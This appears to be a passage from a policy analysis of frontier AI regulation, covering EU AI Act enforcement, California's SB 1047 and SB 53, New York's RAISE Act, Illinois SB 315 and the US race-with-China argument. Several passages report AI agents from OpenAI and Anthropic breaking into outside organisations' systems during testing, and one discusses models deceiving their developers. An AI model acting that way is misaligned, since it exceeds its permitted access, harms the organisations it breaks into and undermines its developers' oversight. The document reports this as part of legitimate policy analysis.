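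American officials also objected. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported in July.

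The Commission eventually proposed a delay in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, delays of 16 and 12 months. The package also tightened the law in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. That ban applied from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

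The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for frontier models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. The delay to the high-risk rules mostly helps companies that make or use AI for purposes such as hiring or lending, among them many European manufacturers and banks. Frontier developers benefit only where they sell such systems themselves. The letter's signatories got a delay only for the high-risk rules, and it was shorter than they had requested. Their influence on that delay is uncertain, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and the Commission gave this as its reason.

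### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now request technical records, examine models, question a company's staff and order changes, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) describes. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Such a restriction comes close to an emergency stop order within Europe, though it would not stop the developer from running the model elsewhere.

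The maximum fine for breaching the frontier duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is 0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million. The threat of the fine alone would justify a precaution that costs €50 million if it removed more than a one-in-twelve chance of the maximum penalty. The incentive is strong only if the company expects officials to detect breaches and punish them fully.

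Detection depends on staff. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for safety rules, wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and to use its powers early, because she expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

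The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some makers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine it.

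Virkkunen at first declined to name the companies, but in October she told dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers concluded that it did not cover the break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

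The official's reading is plausible but far from certain. The second of the four duties expressly covers risks from a model's development, and the exemption, which is meant for work before a model's release, applies less clearly when a company tests a model it already sells. But a developer can argue that an escape does not turn an unreleased model into a product. A court may have to decide. Until then, the Act's protection is least certain before release, when an advanced model may already be able to do damage.

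The incidents also exposed a weakness in the reporting duty, which depends on companies' own monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but on 6 November the office sent them further questions about how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, even if it faces a penalty for reporting late.

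In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced a fine under the frontier rules.

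### Whether regulation has cost Europeans access

Altman's warning in London was one version of a common argument, that strict rules will leave Europeans without the best models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tests this argument. It lists 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records whether each reached the EU and Britain at the same time as the United States. For those that came late or not at all, it gives the most likely reason, based on public sources.

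Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Of the 68 cases across both markets, the researchers attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. The developers are therefore right that regulation has reduced Europeans' access to some releases. But the EU had to wait only once for the model that then ranked highest on an index of capabilities. The web version of that model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, arrived 71 days late, though software developers in Europe could build on the model from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share among the four companies.

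The main obstacle was the EU's general data protection law (GDPR), especially its rules on training models with personal data, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its study had little chance of detecting such delays. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the eight-year study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

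The comparison with Britain, which has similar data protection law but no AI Act, does not isolate the Act's effect either. Most of the releases came before the Act's duties applied, and the researchers attribute the gap of four percentage points to the EU's stricter enforcement of data protection law and slower guidance on how that law applies to language models. Their judgements about causes rely on public information, including companies' own explanations, and a company that opposes a rule has a reason to blame it. The study has not been formally peer reviewed.

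Delays became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, when the Act's duties applied but could not yet be enforced, the researchers found no public release that came late to the EU or Britain. Some models went only to selected organisations, and Anthropic withdrew two because of American export controls. GovAI concluded that the US government's national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

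## American states: from a vetoed liability bill to disclosure and audits, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed a bill that was stricter than the European law in some respects. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have let the state sue violators for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws that mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

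### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that adapted another developer's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 further operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

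The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". One kind was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by a cyber attack on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also included other comparably serious harms, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

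Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against intruders, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything except training, testing or legal compliance. The limit on internal use would have covered advanced systems that companies never sell.

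SB 1047 would have relied on audits and reporting, without requiring developers to get a licence or advance approval for a model. An outside auditor with access to unredacted records would have examined each developer every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. An incident would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example through the theft of model weights, even if nobody had been hurt.

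The bill also applied to companies that rent out very large computing clusters, defined partly by a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. It required them to identify a customer before the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to switch off the machines. At full theoretical speed, a cluster with the minimum capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

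The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights did not have to recall them. But it still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, which worried Meta and others that give their models away.

### What liability can and cannot do

One advantage of liability is that companies choose their own precautions, so officials do not have to know which work best. American courts already hold companies liable for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would have spelled out that duty for frontier developers and listed what a court should consider, including the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. The comparison would have encouraged developers to keep up with their competitors, but if most of the industry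 took too little care, a developer that did the same might have looked reasonable.

The attorney general could have sought damages and a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers, and allowed courts to hold related companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

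No such clause can make a company pay more than it and its affiliates own. A hypothetical developer worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it before going bankrupt. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion a year to society but only $100 million to the developer. If victims could prove the cause in only half of such cases, its value to the developer would fall to $50 million. If the precaution cost $300 million a year, a developer that considered only its finances would refuse to pay for it, however strict the liability law was.

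Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap, though SB 1047 did not require it. If the developer in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover, victims could recover a fifth of their losses instead of a tenth. An insurer able to measure the risk would also lower the premium by about $100 million a year once the developer took the precaution. The developer's total gain would then be $200 million, still less than the $300 million cost. Insurers could further strengthen the developer's incentive by inspecting developers and refusing to cover those with poor controls, much as they already do with industrial plants.

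However, insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. A single fault in a widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas insurers depend on most customers not claiming in the same year. Cover of $100 billion may not be for sale at any price, since that is about what insurers worldwide paid for all natural disasters in a recent year.

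The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, but the law caps what they owe. It guarantees some compensation, but the cap reduces the incentive to be careful. A court order to stop is more useful than damages for harms that no company could pay for, and SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek such an order.

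### The dispute over the bill

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) would have created a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. The full Senate approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew over the summer. In July Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill only if he changed it, and in August he accepted several of the company's proposals.

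The August amendments replaced the planned oversight division with a nine-member board with a narrower role. They removed the threat of a perjury charge for false statements to the state and limited the main civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. This was a real concession, because a developer can take reasonable care and still be unable to assure anyone that its model is safe.

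After these changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle risks to national security. Wiener replied that leaving the state would not exempt a company, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business there. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta argued that liability under the bill would discourage companies from publishing model weights.

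The prominent start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill as a threat to small companies. Hardly any start-ups would have been covered, because very few could spend $100 million on training a model. The investors' argument about indirect effects was better, because many start-ups build their products on published model weights and would suffer if Meta stopped releasing them. The Chamber of Commerce was among those that asked for a veto, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

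Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would have been subject to it. So did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. Some employees of AI companies disagreed with their employers. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, began with an open letter about AI in general, in which current and former employees of frontier companies warned of dangers as serious as human extinction. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked Newsom to sign SB 1047.

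ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener described the bill as a way to write into law commitments that large AI companies had already made. He had a point, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the Seoul commitments that May. Under SB 1047, a court rather than the company would have decided whether a model was too risky to release. The companies objected more to who would judge them, and at what cost, than to the principle that some models should not be released.

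### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) emphasised the industry's opposition, but that opposition does not prove why he vetoed the bill. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave three main reasons. First, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. Second, it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data. Third, regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and keep pace with the technology.

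The point about small models is sound, but it is a reason for a broader law, or for a threshold that officials can lower, not for leaving the largest models without a law. SB 1047 would have let officials change the compute threshold every year, though the $100 million minimum would have limited how many smaller models they could cover. Newsom also weakened his own objection a year after the veto, when he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of that law's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A rough threshold arguably matters less when the duties are light, but it is just as likely to give false reassurance.

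His second reason, that governments should regulate uses of AI, repeats the argument that IBM made in the Senate in 2023 and that France, Germany and Italy made in Brussels. Regulating uses works well for hiring or lending, where the person using the system controls the setting, but Senator Hirono's objection still applies to general-purpose models.

Newsom rejected two other arguments that opponents had used, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. The groups behind the bill, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They took encouragement from the attention the bill had received and said they would continue to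 work on legislation.

### Whether there was too little evidence to regulate

The veto message's third reason is the most serious, because a rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger can waste money and still leave people unprotected. SB 1047 would have required courts to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable. Because the available tests were unreliable, two experts could have disagreed about the same model. A developer might have withheld a harmless model, or released a dangerous one after tests found nothing.

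After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to propose a better approach. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, nevertheless rejected the idea that governments must wait for harm to occur before acting. The report said good evidence also includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and experience from other industries. It recommended greater transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, but did not endorse any particular bill.

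Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) went further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that demanding strong evidence before any regulation leads governments to neglect certain risks. This is because new kinds of harm leave no record to study, some harms are hard to measure, and developers decide how much outsiders learn about their systems. They compared the AI debate with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies called for more research to delay regulation. They proposed starting with rules that produce evidence and listed 15 goals for them, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

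The historical comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels warrants caution because the warnings proved correct in both cases. A fair test would include technologies whose critics turned out to be wrong. The comparison also cannot show that AI developers are acting in bad faith. But the proposed solution doesn't depend on the comparison. If officials lack evidence because companies hold it, requiring companies to disclose it is justified even if the danger later proves small.

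The evidence argument therefore gives some reason to reject SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which required judgements that the available tests could not fully support. But Newsom's veto also blocked the bill's requirements for audits and incident reports. The argument gives very little reason to reject these, because they would have supplied some of the evidence he wanted.

### The laws that passed

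Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was presented as a response to the working group's report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state a confidential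 summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The law doesn't set a required level of safety, but a developer can be fined for breaking its own published rules.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than in its final form. An industry-funded election campaign later targeted its sponsor in the state Assembly, Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to replace most of it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

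The replacement text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), copies much of SB 53 word for word but is stricter in a few places. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and the state must agree to any change in the three-month schedule for internal risk reports. New York also created an office in its financial services department to administer the law and make further rules. A large developer must register with this office, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information.

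Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The table compares the three laws with SB 1047. The New York fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the Illinois fines and dates from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the Illinois reporting deadlines from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

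| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California | Large frontier developers, following the California model |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases |
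| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Audits and main penalties from 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

These similarities weaken the developers' complaint that state laws conflict. Levi and colleagues call the laws an emerging patchwork, while DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging de facto national standard for transparency. For frontier developers, the second description is more accurate, because the laws share most of their definitions and duties. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours can also meet a 15-day limit. It still has to file in three states and deal with three authorities, which adds some expense, but complying with one law doesn't require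 breaking another. The complaint may be stronger for the many state laws on other uses of AI. Developers have used it to ask Congress to preempt all of these laws.

### What the opponents of SB 53 and RAISE obtained

SB 53 was already a much milder bill than SB 1047, and legislators weakened it again before passing it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes and says that they were made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators

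- dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, leaving a state department to make recommendations;
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
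- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- kept assessments of internally used models out of public view.

This is stronger evidence of influence than the record contains for the Brussels negotiations, because the legislature's own analysts attribute the changes to the opposition. The opponents listed in their analysis are business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, while Anthropic supported it. The analysis does not show which group obtained which change, and Wiener also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed his last bill.

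Several of the concessions conflict with the case for collecting evidence first. Officials would have learned more about how dangerous the models are from audits, reports of near misses and public risk assessments. The committee cited the "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues, but the final bill produces less evidence than the version the committee had earlier approved by 10 votes to none.

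New York made comparable concessions. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. The replacement has no such ban. It lowers the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. It also gives companies more time to prepare.

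Fines of this size can do little by themselves. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the AI Act. California's section on fines also covers only large developers, although companies below the revenue threshold must report critical incidents and publish basic information about their models. The laws depend more on the embarrassment of being caught and the risk that a false public statement will be used against the company in another lawsuit.

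### Who will audit the auditors

The Illinois audit requirement restores part of what Newsom vetoed in SB 1047 and California then removed from SB 53. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's safety framework provisions. The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply and make recommendations, as DLA Piper explains. An auditor can still find a developer fully compliant when its framework is weak. SB 1047 would have gone further by having auditors check compliance with all of a developer's safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care.

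The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hesitate to offend a valuable customer. Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed institutions for auditing AI, but neither had become law by the end of that year. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have set up a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their honesty and independence and a way for people to report misconduct. The register would have helped developers and officials recognise a qualified auditor, but the bill would not have required anyone to hire one.

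SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state approve independent private bodies to set standards and certify AI systems. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on the size of the harm. In the invented example above, liability covers only a tenth of a trillion-dollar disaster, so a rigorous inspection could easily be worth more than the incentive the public gives up. For ordinary injuries that a company can afford to compensate, liability works reasonably well, and the protection would weaken that incentive. Certifiers that compete for customers would also have a reason to be lenient, so the state would have to supervise them closely and withdraw its approval from careless ones.

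### Early compliance with SB 53

Only California's law was in force during 2026, and it gives outsiders little information to judge compliance by. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the summaries will not name the companies and do not begin until January 2027. The main evidence of compliance is the published frameworks, and the first public dispute about them was over their wording.

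In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cyber security, and the group said the framework therefore required additional safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The accusation does not establish a violation, but it shows a weakness in the law, which is that a company writes the rule it must follow and can be protected by vague drafting. SB 1047 would have required a protocol specific enough for an outsider to check.

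SB 53 also lets a developer change its own rules at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped a developer from dropping a pledge like Anthropic's promise to pause training, but it would have required the developer to explain why.

The definition of a critical safety incident is another weakness. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test designed to provoke it. It was therefore doubtful whether California law required a report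 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the break-in within 72 hours.

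## Washington in 2025: the race with China, growth and the attempt to block state laws

While California and New York were writing their disclosure laws, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban failed in July 2025, but the Trump administration kept pursuing the same aim through executive orders, agencies and courts. The administration argued mainly that the United States was in a race with China and that state rules would help China win.

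### A new aim for federal policy

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim, and write an action plan within 180 days. The order placed no duties on developers and did not mention catastrophic risks.

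Two days before signing the new order, Trump stood beside Sam Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Private investors were to provide the money, and the figure was only a target. But the announcement linked AI with construction and jobs in the first week of the presidency. By February, NBC Chicago reported, OpenAI was considering sites in 16 states, which gave many politicians a local interest in the company's growth.

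On 11 February Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He also said that when a large company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. That was a fair question about Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, but by 2025 the largest developers were mostly asking for less regulation, and the question applied to those requests too.

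### The developers' requests and the action plan

The White House invited comments on the action plan until 15 March 2025. OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership instead of the licences it had asked for earlier. Developers would share information with the government and receive protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a law. Google wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state rules on frontier development. Anthropic (2025) mainly asked for government testing of models, tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027.

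The table compares the main requests with the plan of 23 July. Its sources are AGORA's unofficial copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025); the headings in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*; and, for Google's position on copyright, SiliconANGLE (2025).

| Request | Made by | Action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier AI | OpenAI, Google | No override, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award money |
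| Protect the use of copyrighted works in training | OpenAI, Google | Nothing |
| Speed up permits and expand the power supply | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes |
| Use more AI in government | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes |
| Test models for national security risks | Anthropic; OpenAI on a voluntary basis | Yes, without a duty on developers to take part |
| Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic | Stronger enforcement of export controls, but no ban on the H20 |

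The plan's wording on state laws was fairly mild. It recommended that agencies limit AI funding if a state's rules might make the money less effective, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan also included the administration's own priorities, such as removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from official guidance on AI risk. Alongside its deregulatory measures, it acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain a model's output and proposed research on the problem.

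Anthropic said in its response to the plan that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but this is weak evidence of influence. The White House received 8,755 comments according to the law firm Mintz (2025), and more than 10,000 according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, so almost any plan would have matched some of them. Trump had also set the direction in January, before the developers wrote their submissions. OpenAI opened its submission by quoting his order, and both OpenAI and Google quoted Vance's speech, so the companies may have asked for what officials already wanted. In California, the legislature's own analysts linked changes in SB 53 to opponents' objections, but there is no such link in the submissions or the federal plan.

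Growth was the other justification for the new policy. OpenAI predicted hundreds of thousands of jobs and warned that investors' money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if America did not move fast. The main obstacles it described were slow permits, a shortage of capital, and power lines that can take ten years or more to complete. A government can remove those obstacles without weakening any safety rule, so the case for growth supports the plan's infrastructure policies much better than it supports blocking state laws.

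### The race argument

As a case against regulation, the race argument depends on three claims:

1. China is close enough behind to take the lead.
2. Rules would slow American developers enough to matter.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks that the rules would reduce.

Suppose a rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe by p, and the catastrophe would do harm H. The rule also adds q to the probability that China takes the lead, which would be a loss of V. The race with China justifies rejecting the rule only if qV > pH. Even someone who thinks V is enormous therefore has to estimate q, which depends on the size of the lead and on how many months of delay the rule would cause.

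#### How close China is

A large American lead over China in AI would leave more room for precautions, but OpenAI and President Trump described the lead in incompatible ways in 2025. In March, OpenAI wrote that the lead is "not wide and is narrowing", and cited DeepSeek's R1 model. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December, he said that there would be only one winner and that America was "winning by a lot", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

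In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. China is close, but every frontier model in that period was American. Some of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, and a company that learns from a competitor's models this way can follow closely without being able to overtake. Epoch's estimate covers only models that outsiders can assess, so the gap between the best internal systems may be larger or smaller.

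#### How much rules slow developers

OpenAI supported its warning about state laws by citing a count of 781 AI bills introduced in 2025. Most bills never become law, and few AI bills concern frontier safety. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* cites the Brookings Institution's finding that most of that year's bills aimed to protect people from misuse of AI, for instance by restricting deepfakes or making chatbots identify themselves.

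The state laws on frontier models mostly require paperwork. If a developer employed 50 people to comply with them, at $400,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year, or 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales. Most of this work can be done while training continues. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 while California's law was in force, and the initial limits on GPT-5.6 came from a federal request, not a state law. These releases don't show how much the state laws slowed the company, since nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them, but they give no sign of a large delay.

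A licence could cause a much longer delay. A six-month approval process would use up most of a seven-month lead in released products. But the developer could continue its research while it waited, and Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to train on the new model's outputs.

#### What losing the lead would mean

The race argument is strongest against a strict rule that only democratic countries adopt, because such a rule may change who controls the technology without reducing the danger. If a model could find software flaws faster than defenders could repair them, a government a few months ahead might be able to disable another country's power grid or military networks. OpenAI warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. In Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even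 when they were clearly malicious. If developers with such weak safeguards led the field, the risks that American rules were meant to reduce would remain, and American regulators could do little about them.

This reasoning applies less well to loss of control, since a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever built it. Some rules also help preserve the lead. Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could seriously damage the whole export control system, which is a reason to make developers protect their weights. Agreement with China could make strict rules less one-sided, and the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to slow approval procedures that only one side adopts, but a poor one to security rules or laws that make companies publish their safety plans.

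House Speaker Mike Johnson applied the argument more broadly in September 2026, saying that a moratorium on AI development would lose America its edge over China but that companies should slow down if they wanted to, according to Roll Call. A voluntary slowdown delays development as much as a compulsory one of the same length. A company can end a voluntary one as soon as a rival catches up, which is an advantage in a race but also means the public cannot rely on it.

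### China regulates its developers too

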